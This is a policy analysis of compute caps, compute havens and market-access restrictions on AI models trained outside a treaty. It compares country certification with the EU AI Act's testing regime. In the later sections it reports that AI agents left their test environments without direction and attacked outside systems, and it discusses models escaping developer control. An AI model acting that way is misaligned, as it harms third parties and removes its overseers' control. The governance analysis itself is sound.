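# Market-access restrictions on AI models trained in non-party jurisdictions

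## Compute caps, havens and the routes by which a foreign-trained model reaches users

A market-access restriction on an AI model is a state's ban on the sale, hosting or use of that model on its territory. Several states already restrict foreign models, mostly Chinese ones, citing nationality and national security. States that agreed to limit how large a model anyone may train would have a different ground for restriction. A developer could train a larger model in a state outside the agreement and offer it to customers in member states, which would then have to decide whether to allow it.

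A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train one model. In training, the developer runs a very large body of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. FLOP are the elementary additions and multiplications that make up this work, and their total measures the size of the training run. States that have joined an agreement setting such a cap are parties to it, and all others are non-parties.

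*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) supports counting training compute on the grounds that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models may be more dangerous. It adds that this relationship is an observed regularity rather than a law of nature, which is why some researchers distrust compute as a measure of risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of dangerous abilities miss the failures nobody has thought to test for, whereas regulators can count compute objectively and act on the count before the model exists.

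States would want to do this jointly because stopping alone achieves little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They mainly fear that people will lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, but they point out that a government worried about mass unemployment or cyberattacks could sign the agreement for those reasons.

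No binding cap on training compute is in force anywhere. Governments have used compute thresholds to trigger other duties. The European Union's AI Act classes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having "systemic risk", and a Biden administration executive order, since withdrawn, required US developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Some 2025 proposals would forbid training above a fixed limit. According to a table in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), that limit is 10^24 FLOP in the proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 10^25 in the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in both *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, sets out a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence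 until 2040.

Political support lags behind the drafting of proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. In September 2026, President Trump again told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Even Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and wants legislation to slow the most advanced work, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

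### Model H

An invented example will fix the sizes. Model H has 200 billion active parameters. (Parameters are the weights; the active ones are those that take part in processing a given piece of text, since many models use only a portion at a time.) Its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which language models divide text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token: two to process the token, and about four to work out how each weight should change. For Model H this gives

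6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The parties' cap in the example is 10^25 FLOP, so Model H used six times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues list two real models, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 4 × 10^24 and roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so Model H took twelve to fifteen times as much compute as these.

A developer could train Model H in about 174 days with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip of the middle 2020s. This assumes that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and that the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which the developer would need only about one in two thousand. They also estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

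### How a state becomes a haven

A compute haven is a non-party state that hosts training runs the parties forbid, and a haven-trained model is one whose main training run took place there and exceeded the cap. Havens are possible because a treaty binds only the states that join it. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a draft treaty on its website. In Article IV, which covers training, each party promises to conduct no run above the threshold and to permit none by "any entity within its jurisdiction". A company in a non-party state has made no such promise, and neither has its government. A party could extend its ban to its own citizens and companies abroad, as some states do for bribery, but the haven's own firms would still be free to train above the cap.

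The incentive to move to a haven is familiar from tax and shipping. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) that developers who find one country's safety requirements too burdensome may move their work to a country with fewer. The host gains investment and perhaps a strategic asset. A haven also becomes more attractive as the parties observe a compute cap more closely, because their own firms then have nothing to sell that is comparable to the models trained there.

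How quickly a haven could emerge depends mostly on how fast a state can acquire chips and build data centres. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) takes as a representative danger a non-party state, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows twelve. Finke regards this scenario as the pessimistic case and thinks it more likely that every state able to host such work would sign. Scher and colleagues similarly expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, or to suppress the work of those that hold out. Nobody has yet negotiated such an agreement, so these forecasts are untested.

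Senator Bernie Sanders wrote a provision for hold-out countries into the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would bar exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those it demands at home. This would limit the hardware that enters a haven, whereas a market-access restriction limits the models that come out of it.

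### Five routes into a party state

By the time Model H is on sale, its training run is over and the compute cap can no longer prevent it. The parties would need further rules to keep the model out, and those rules would be effective only if they could be enforced against someone with staff, property or a licence inside the party state. Who that is depends on how the model reaches users.

The easiest way for a developer to reach users in a party state is to host the model abroad. The weights stay on servers in the haven, and users query the model over the internet. Unless the developer has an office or assets in the party state, that state's government has little power over it. The government can, however, order internet providers to block the service's addresses, app stores to remove its app, and banks and card networks to refuse to process payments to it. It can also forbid its agencies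 and companies to use the service.

Alternatively, a cloud company may run a copy of Model H on servers in the party's territory and sell access to it. The authorities can then close the service with one order to the company, which has a local address and much to lose if it disobeys. This is the most favourable case for the authorities, but some customers rent bare machines and load their own software, and the cloud company may not know that they are running Model H unless the law obliges it to find out.

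The third route is downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A provider can cut off a customer or shut down the service when it hosts a model, but it cannot recall weights it has released. At one byte per parameter, 200 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive (the full file would be larger if Model H has parameters beyond the active ones). A party could order any website that stores the file on its territory to remove it, and order internet providers to block foreign sites that carry it. To control copies already downloaded, it would have to order the people who hold them, and each of them can make more.

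A user may also use Model H without knowing it, as a component of another firm's product. An accounting program might pass difficult questions to Model H, or a maker of customer-service software might build its product on a modified copy and sell it under its own brand. The party could order the seller to remove the component or, if the seller is foreign, order the importer to stop importing the product. Either firm can comply only if it knows which models its suppliers used, so the party would also have to require firms to ask their suppliers and keep records.

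The last route is through goods and services made with the model's help. An engineering firm in the haven might use Model H to design a pump, or a law firm there might use it to draft a contract, and then sell the result to a customer in a party state. The pump or contract crosses the border, but no part of the model does. The authorities could order importers to refuse such goods, or to obtain a declaration from the maker that no haven-trained model was used, but inspecting the pump would not expose a false declaration. Extending the ban to these goods and services would affect a large share of ordinary trade with the haven, but without that extension, customers in the party states could still buy the results of Model H's work from firms abroad.

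### Process rules and product rules

A limit on salmonella in eggs is a product rule, which covers what a thing is or does, and a food inspector can check it by testing the egg. A ban on eggs from caged hens is a process rule, which covers how a thing was made. Both kinds are common in law, but a process rule like this one needs evidence from the farm, because no test of the egg will show with certainty whether the hen lived in a cage.

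A compute cap is a process rule. It forbids an act of production that is over before anyone sells the model. Suppose a firm in a party state trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the cap, and through better data and methods matches Model H on every test. Finke expects better data and methods to keep improving models under a cap, and Scher and colleagues want restrictions on research partly to prevent this. The two models would behave alike and might differ only in whether their training was lawful, so an examiner who saw only their answers could not tell which one to exclude.

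To apply the rule at the border, officials would therefore need to know the model's training provenance, meaning who trained it, where, when and with how much compute. Marwala suggests requiring developers to keep auditable records of training and testing, which he calls "governance passports", as a condition of market access. An honest passport from a developer in a haven would disclose the facts that exclude its model from the market.

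Lawmakers can also write the prohibition as a product rule. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, defines the forbidden system by its abilities, chiefly whether it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The bill would ban development as well as deployment, but its test does not consider how many FLOP were used to train the system. Such a test might therefore allow Model H, while a smaller model that stayed within the cap might be banned.

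The best type of border rule depends on which harm the parties fear. If the harm comes from use, as when a criminal asks a model for help with a cyberattack, compute is a crude guide to which models to keep out. If the harm comes from the existence of very large models anywhere, because one might be stolen or escape its developer's control, refusing Model H entry does not reduce the danger it poses. The refusal could still cut the income that would pay for its successor, but an argument for the ban on that ground depends on whether developers respond to the loss.

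### Models that change after training

Model H can be modified after it leaves the haven and before it reaches users. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. A firm in a party state that downloaded Model H and fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of medical text would use about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.002 percent of the compute used in the haven run. The resulting model would have different weights and a new speciality, and the firm could give it any name, but almost all of the compute used to train it would have been used in the haven.

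In distillation, a developer collects a large number of answers from a stronger model and trains a second model to produce similar ones. This transfers ability without copying any weights, so hosted access to the stronger model is enough. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the cap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that one benefit of slowing American companies is that Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from.

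People who accept the need for a cap still disagree about what to do with Model H. Some would admit only models trained in countries certified as enforcing the rules, some would test each model regardless of where it was trained, and others would leave the market open or focus on controlling chips. They disagree mainly about whether losing customers changes how a haven behaves, whether anyone can determine and prove a model's origin after others have altered it, and whether a block would work in practice and survive a legal challenge.

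## The case for admitting only models trained in certified countries

The most detailed plan for conditional market access would assess the country where a model was trained, without examining the model itself at the border. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose AI regulation meets an agreed standard. Participating countries would then refuse AI products from uncertified countries. They modelled the organisation on bodies that already set standards for airlines, shipping and banks. The twelve co-authors are mostly academics and policy researchers, and two are from Microsoft.

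Trager and colleagues argue that strict rules can put a country's AI firms at a disadvantage against foreign firms, which gives each government a reason to regulate less than it otherwise would. Conditional market access would reverse this incentive, they argue, because firms in countries with lax rules would lose their foreign customers. They also expect firms in strict countries to support the scheme, since those firms want their foreign rivals to face the same rules. They cite the view that this motive helped persuade American industry to support the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

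The plan covers only civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. It would not apply to Model H if the haven's army trained the model for its own use.

### Standards, certificates and the border

The organisation would begin by writing minimum standards together with national regulators and firms. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a country would have to run a licensing system with three parts:

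- A developer would need a licence for any model above a threshold of, for example, 10^24 FLOP. Before training, it would tell the national regulator which data, procedures and hardware it meant to use, and the developer or an outside body would assess the risks. The regulator would be able to check that the run took place on the declared hardware, and would control access to the finished model.
- A firm that trains models on a large scale would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its record of obeying the rules.
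- A data centre operator with more than about 1,000 data-centre chips would have to account for every chip it bought, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse computing power to unlicensed firms and projects.

The chip threshold and the compute threshold for a licence fit together reasonably well. On the chip assumptions used for Model H, 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so an operator just below the chip threshold could still train a model that needs a licence, though training Model H would take nearly five years. A developer could shorten that time by spreading the run over several small centres, so the paper suggests that regulators consider where chips are located and how they are connected.

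The scheme could include a compute cap as well as licences, because the proposal leaves the content of the standards open. According to a footnote in the proposal, a strict cap could help to manage the risk from models of unprecedented size. If the parties made their cap of 10^25 FLOP one of the standards, a country that allowed the training of Model H could not obtain a certificate.

The organisation would examine a country's laws and its capacity to enforce them before deciding whether to certify it. Trager and colleagues compare this with the work of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. The FATF assesses both whether a country has rules and what they achieve. A state too small or poor to build its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, but would remain responsible for punishing any that break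 the rules.

The main argument for certifying countries rather than firms is that it protects trade secrets. International inspectors who looked closely enough at a leading developer to judge its safety would probably learn how it trains its models, and that knowledge could spread to rival states. A national regulator can keep the knowledge within the country. Certification would also spare regulators some work by letting them rely on their counterparts abroad, without whom it is almost impossible for one regulator to examine a product assembled from parts made in many countries.

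Under this rule, officials in a party state would only have to establish where each foreign model was trained, not how many FLOP its training used. A smaller model trained in the haven with 10^23 FLOP would therefore be banned along with Model H, unless the parties limited the ban to large models. This would hurt the smaller model's developer, but it would also give every AI firm in the haven a reason to lobby for a cap. The rule could also wrongly admit models, since a firm in a certified country that secretly exceeded the cap could sell its model freely until somebody discovered the breach.

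Each participating state would then pass a law allowing the import or sale of relevant AI products only if their supply chains lie entirely within certified countries. It could also ban exports of chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. For the export ban, Trager and colleagues point to existing arrangements on missile technology and on materials for chemical and biological weapons, in which governments share information about sensitive exports and agree not to supply a buyer that another member has refused. The import ban would reduce the haven's income, and the export ban would raise its costs. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, treats the import ban as one of the standards and the export ban as a possible addition. They think a few major states could start the scheme.

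The paper admits that software is harder to control than physical goods and predicts that governments would have to develop their export-control methods further. An appendix argues that trade law would permit the restrictions.

### Making enforcement a condition of membership

A weaker version of the scheme would let each participating country decide whether to impose the trade restrictions. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) calls this "basic" enforcement. It is weaker because Model H may be good and cheap, and a party that admits it gets the whole benefit while the damage to the ban falls on everyone. The other parties could punish that party, but that would disrupt their own trade, and each would prefer to leave the job to somebody else.

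Harack's "strong" enforcement requires a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can obtain a certificate. If a certified party repeals its ban to buy Model H, it no longer meets the standard, and the organisation withdraws its certificate. The other parties' laws already exclude AI products from uncertified countries, so the country's AI firms lose those markets at once, and it may also lose its chip supply. No government has to propose sanctions or persuade others to join. The governments would have to act together only if they wanted to spare the defector, by changing the standards or amending their laws. Trager and colleagues regard this reversal of the usual collective-action problem as a main strength of the design, and say that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of shipping regulation.

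However, the penalty is automatic only after a state loses its certificate, and someone must first decide to withdraw it. The authors acknowledge that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. They suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Those states' certificates would also be the hardest to withdraw. If the board hesitated to decertify one of them, the problem of collective punishment would return, with the argument now taking place inside the organisation.

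The strong version would take more political will to launch, and the paper warns that it could be unstable. If a key state left, others might follow, and the scheme might shrink to its weaker version or collapse. In the paper's view, losing a few large markets could be enough.

In an invented example, five members have AI markets of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 units, and access to each market is worth its size to every other member. Any member could gain 40 units by dropping the ban and buying Model H, but would lose access to the other members' markets. With all five inside, even the largest member would lose 60 units by leaving, so none has a reason to leave. If a member of size 10 leaves anyway, perhaps after an election, each of the others still has at least 50 units to lose and stays. If the largest leaves, the member of size 25 has only 35 units to lose and leaves too. The last three then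 have at most 25 units each to lose, so they also leave. A real departure could do more damage, because a large member that makes chips or leading models would take them with it, making the countries outside more attractive partners.

A notice period would slow such a cascade. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement limiting AI, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Harack considers it an advantage that states can build the certification scheme from domestic laws and an independent organisation, without a treaty. But a legislature can usually repeal its own law without warning other countries, so such a scheme would need some other way to bind its members to a delay. Finke also thinks that a party might justify leaving by pointing to an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members. In that case,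 a successful haven would give members a reason to abandon the import ban that was meant to deter havens.

### The evidence from aviation and money laundering

In civil aviation, a UN agency called the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state supervises its airlines and airports, but it cannot ground any airline. The American aviation regulator can bar all of a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's supervision falls short of the international standard, and China and the European Union have related rules. Even a careful airline can therefore lose access to a market because its government supervises poorly. Trager and colleagues want to apply the same principle to AI. States that fall short can get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, for example, experts from four countries travelled there to train local staff.

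The paper reports that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when the agency was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. FATF puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on "black" or "grey" lists, and the paper reports that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. It adds in a footnote that trends in money laundering, and therefore FATF's effectiveness, are inherently hard to assess.

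Flying became far safer under this regime, but the accident figures cannot establish how much of the improvement came from the threat of exclusion. Engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same 75 years, and there is no comparable world without the regime. The money-laundering figures are more relevant because they concern what governments did. Compliance doubled in ten years, as one would expect if listing puts pressure on governments, although other causes could have contributed. But a country can adopt every recommended rule and still catch few launderers.

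This gap would be more serious for a compute cap. Controls on money laundering may do some good even if a quarter of countries ignore them. If a quarter of countries ignored a compute cap, there would be dozens of possible havens, and the developer of Model H needs only one with 10,000 chips. Exclusion is also easier to enforce under the two older regimes. An airline must land in a country to serve it, and a foreign bank needs local banks to handle its payments there, but the developer of Model H can reach users over the internet from abroad. The precedents support the claim that governments will change their laws to keep access to large markets. They are much weaker evidence that every government would do so, or that the forbidden activity would stop.

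Steven Hoffman and colleagues found in 2022 that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. According to Trager and colleagues, the same study found that agreements whose enforcement provisions are linked to trade and finance were the most likely to succeed. This is encouraging for conditional market access, but states may accept trade penalties mainly in areas where they already intend to comply, in which case the penalties would explain only part of the success.

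### Does the ban reach a car designed with Model H?

The wording of the import rule varies across the proposal. The abstract would prohibit "goods whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions. The enforcement chapter uses a narrower phrase, "relevant AI products". A box listing states' duties includes import standards under which "any AI involved in product development" must have been trained in a certified country.

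The ban covers at least models, access to models, and goods or services that contain a model. On a wider reading, it also covers anything made with a model's help.

| Import into a party state | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Model H over the internet | Barred | Barred |
| A car whose voice assistant runs on Model H | Barred | Barred |
| A car that engineers designed with Model H, with no AI on board | Admitted | Barred |
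| A market report that a consultant wrote with Model H | Admitted | Barred |
| A program that Model H wrote but that does not call on it | Admitted | Barred |

The narrow rule is easier to apply, because there is at least a model to look for, but it puts the parties' own manufacturers at a disadvantage. A carmaker in the haven may use Model H to design its cars and then sell them in the party states, where local carmakers must compete without it. The better Model H is, the more reason local carmakers have to move design work to the haven or buy it from firms there. The developer would lose its direct customers in the party states but would still earn money from foreign firms that sell there.

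A wide rule would remove this advantage, but with much greater drawbacks. A modern car has thousands of parts from a long chain of suppliers, and any of their engineers might have asked Model H a question. Trager and colleagues set no minimum amount of help needed to exclude a product, so a strict reading would bar the car because one supplier used the model for a spreadsheet. They discuss timber certification, in which inspectors follow the wood from forest to shop because nobody can tell well-sourced wood from other wood by looking at it. This works because inspectors have a physical material to follow, whereas a finished car, like the pump designed with Model H, may hold no trace of the model's help.

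It is also unclear what counts as part of an AI product's supply chain. A rule requiring every link to be in a certified country would exclude a model trained in a party state if contractors in an uncertified country had labelled some of its data. Under the rule in the box, only the place of training matters, so the same model would be admitted. Lawmakers would have to choose between the two, and the stricter rule would hurt poorer countries that sell services such as data labelling but train no large models.

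The narrow reading fits the paper's fullest description of the import rule and is the only one a customs service could plausibly enforce across ordinary trade. Governments could extend the rule to a few sectors where they already demand detailed records from suppliers.

### Later proposals and the problem of market size

Later writers have adopted the idea of an enforceable condition more readily than the full scheme. Scholefield and colleagues compare certification with the European Union's AI Act, which keeps systems that break its rules out of the EU market. They think adoption by the United States and China could give other states a powerful incentive to sign, and they rank trade and sharing AI's benefits as the most promising inducements. But the treaty they recommend relies on audits, reporting and oversight of chips, and its listed provisions do not include an import ban.

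The comparison with banking came up again in 2026. At the G7 summit that June, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body under American leadership. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to accept the offer if the standards have force comparable to FATF's blacklists or national regulators' capital rules for banks. Its proposed standards concern competition and access to computing power, so it supports the method of enforcement but does not propose a limit on training. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI.

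Middle powers, loosely defined as advanced or influential economies without a frontier AI developer, must govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. Access to their markets is therefore one of the few things they can bargain with. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about AI agents that would refuse to break a designated treaty, suggests in passing that middle powers could admit only AI agents that comply with certain standards. This condition would apply to an agent's behavior, so a model from an uncertified country could in principle meet it.

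Few middle powers have the laws that a certification scheme would rely on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the public bodies set up to test models lacked the power to act on their findings. These states would have to write and enforce rules at home before a club of them could credibly certify any country.

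If the United States and China stayed outside the agreement, certified countries would have to do without the leading models, because models trained in those two countries would be barred. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites estimates that private investment in AI came to almost $286 billion in the United States in 2025, and argues that no coalition of middle powers could approach such sums. Without good substitutes, the certified countries' threat to exclude those models would be weak. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls it unrealistic to pursue this kind of leverage. Leicht accepts that, in legal principle, domestic rules on market entry do not regulate development abroad, but thinks developers could not feasibly build wholly separate AI products for such a market.

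Whether a developer can serve two markets separately matters a great deal for a cap. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about this in Europe. Some expect companies to sell the same model everywhere and only add paperwork there. Others reply that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that varying these between markets would be costly for companies.

The developer of Model H could not use paperwork to bring it within a compute cap, because its training compute is the same wherever it is sold. But the developer could train a second model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a certified country, adding 15 percent to the compute it had already used. It could then sell the smaller model in the party states and Model H everywhere else. The developer would lose only the extra amount that customers in the party states would have paid for the better model, plus the cost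 of training the smaller one. To prevent this, the parties would have to refuse licences to any firm that exceeds the cap abroad, and they would need to know which firms had done so.

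## The case for testing the model and ignoring where it was trained

A country could treat Model H like an imported toy, which anyone may sell if it meets the same safety standard as a locally made one. Regulators would assess what the model can do and how well its developer controls the risks, regardless of where it was trained. The European Union has gone furthest in writing such a rule into law.

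### How the EU reaches a foreign developer

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the law to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever the provider is established. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and the European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video.

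The Commission also reads "placing on the market" broadly. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the Union through an online interface, a download, a cloud service or an application built on it. Internal use can count too if it is essential to a service for other people. The Act would therefore apply to Model H whether Europeans queried it on servers in the haven, rented it from a cloud company, downloaded it or bought a product that contained it.

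Goods and services made with Model H's help are a harder case. Article 2 also covers firms abroad that supply or use an AI system whose output people use in the Union. (An AI system is a finished application such as a chatbot, not the model inside it.) On that wording, the Act applies to a law firm in the haven that uses a chatbot built on Model H to draft a contract for a client in Lisbon. The firm would have few duties, though, because most of the Act's duties for firms that use AI concern high-risk purposes, such as choosing whom to hire. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later.

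The heaviest duties for models begin at the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Unlike the parties' cap, this threshold does not prohibit larger training runs, but the Act presumes that a model above it is as capable as the most advanced ones. The provider must test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware that holds it. These duties also apply to developers who release their weights openly.

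Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Model H would cross it about 29 days into its 174-day run, but its developer would know from the plans well before that. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model once it finds out. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

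A provider outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it before offering the model. This gives the authorities a local contact, but only if the developer complies. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act covers importers and distributors of AI systems but not of general-purpose models. If the developer of Model H ignored the Act, the Commission could not pursue an importer of the model instead.

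### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a provider to reduce a risk (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A misleading answer to a demand for information is itself grounds for a fine.

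Sources disagree about whether the European Commission can remove a model from the market. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, cannot restrict models and can at most impose fines. Much of this disagreement comes from the wording of the law. In the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses, but the article does not empower it to remove the model directly. The threat of a fine may be enough to make a company with offices and customers in Europe comply. The developer of Model H could refuse and not pay if it had no assets there.

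So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign model providers in the Union. MLex reports that they went to more than 30 companies worldwide. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office sent its requests after judging that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient.

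The European Commission has used its power to demand information from non-European providers. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of it fining one or asking one to withdraw a model. It prefers to begin with informal talks, which *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the "first tool of choice". The AI Act shows that a jurisdiction with a large market can impose duties on foreign developers and get them to hand over documents, but it has not yet shown that the EU can keep out a developer that refuses to cooperate.

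### Similar rules elsewhere

California also regulates models regardless of where the developer is based. Its 2025 frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Schwab and colleagues note, so Model H would fall below the threshold. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), explains that the law's main disclosure duties take effect at deployment and that retraining compute counts toward the threshold. If the developer used a little over 4 × 10^25 FLOP to retrain Model H, the law would cover the new version.

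China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator must have other agencies take technical steps against it. The rules mostly cover the content a service provides to its users, and they set no compute threshold.

Support for testing has spread beyond regulators. In November 2026 a committee of the China-based World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report co-led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) whose contributors included staff of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The report defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and that countries coordinate their evaluations so that the results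 are comparable. A regulator in one country could then use a test done in another, including a haven.

### Why a common standard appeals

Under a common standard, nobody has to prove where a model came from. If a firm fine-tunes Model H and sells it under a new name, a customs officer would have to work out which model it was built from, but a tester can examine it like any other product. (EU guidelines give the firm a provider's duties only if it used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.) The Act does depend on one fact about training, the amount of compute, which providers must record in their technical documentation. But compute only creates a presumption. A provider above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much compute, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. If a firm in a party state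 matched Model H with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could place both models under the same duties.

Equal treatment also makes the rule easier to defend, politically and under trade law, because a government that bans a foreign model while allowing an equally capable domestic one appears to be protecting its own industry. The haven's developers cannot change where or how they trained a model, but equal treatment gives them a reason to add safeguards and submit it for testing. The haven's smaller models could stay on sale, whereas certifying countries would exclude them along with Model H.

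Testing all models to a common standard can also catch a dangerous model made at home or in a trusted country. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A similar incident at Anthropic followed. The members of any certification scheme would want the United States to join. Once the country was certified, the other members would admit its models without testing them and rely on American regulators to find such faults.

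This approach assumes that the tests are good and that someone has time to run them. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that tests miss the failures nobody thought of. Staffing is also a problem. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Most other governments are less prepared. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found most weak in technical evaluation and in checking that developers comply.

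### When Model H passes every test

Supporters of a compute cap object that a very large model could be stolen or escape as soon as it exists, before its developer sells anything. It also gives rivals a reason to train a larger one. If Model H passes every test, the party states will allow the sale of a model that they agreed nobody should make.

The incidents of 2026 support this objection's point about escape, since the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were not yet on sale. Schwab and colleagues cite similar evidence from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. A regulator that waits for a product to reach the market would be too late to prevent such events.

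One weakness of the AI Act is that Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers and lawmakers disagree about how this applies when a model breaks out of a laboratory. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this leaves too much legal uncertainty. In his view, the risk arises once the technology exists, whether or not the public can use it. Even the Commission's broader reading would do little about a haven, because the duties for model providers would not apply if the developer of Model H used it only at home and never offered it in the Union.

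If the parties kept a cap on training at home, a common standard would also treat firms less equally than it appears to. A company in a party state would break the law by training Model H, while a foreign rival could train the same model abroad and sell it in that state. Some companies would respond by moving their largest training runs to the haven and importing the models. The cap would then change where developers train large models but might do little to reduce how many they train.

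Defenders of testing can reply that a product standard may include duties that begin before the sale. The AI Act already does this to some extent, since its security requirements cover the physical infrastructure as well as the model. A developer in a haven must therefore protect its weights from theft if it wants European customers. Huxiu's commentary reports that an Illinois law names development among the activities that bring a company under its rules, and predicts that regulators will demand more from companies during training. Such duties could make a large training run safer but would not prohibit it.

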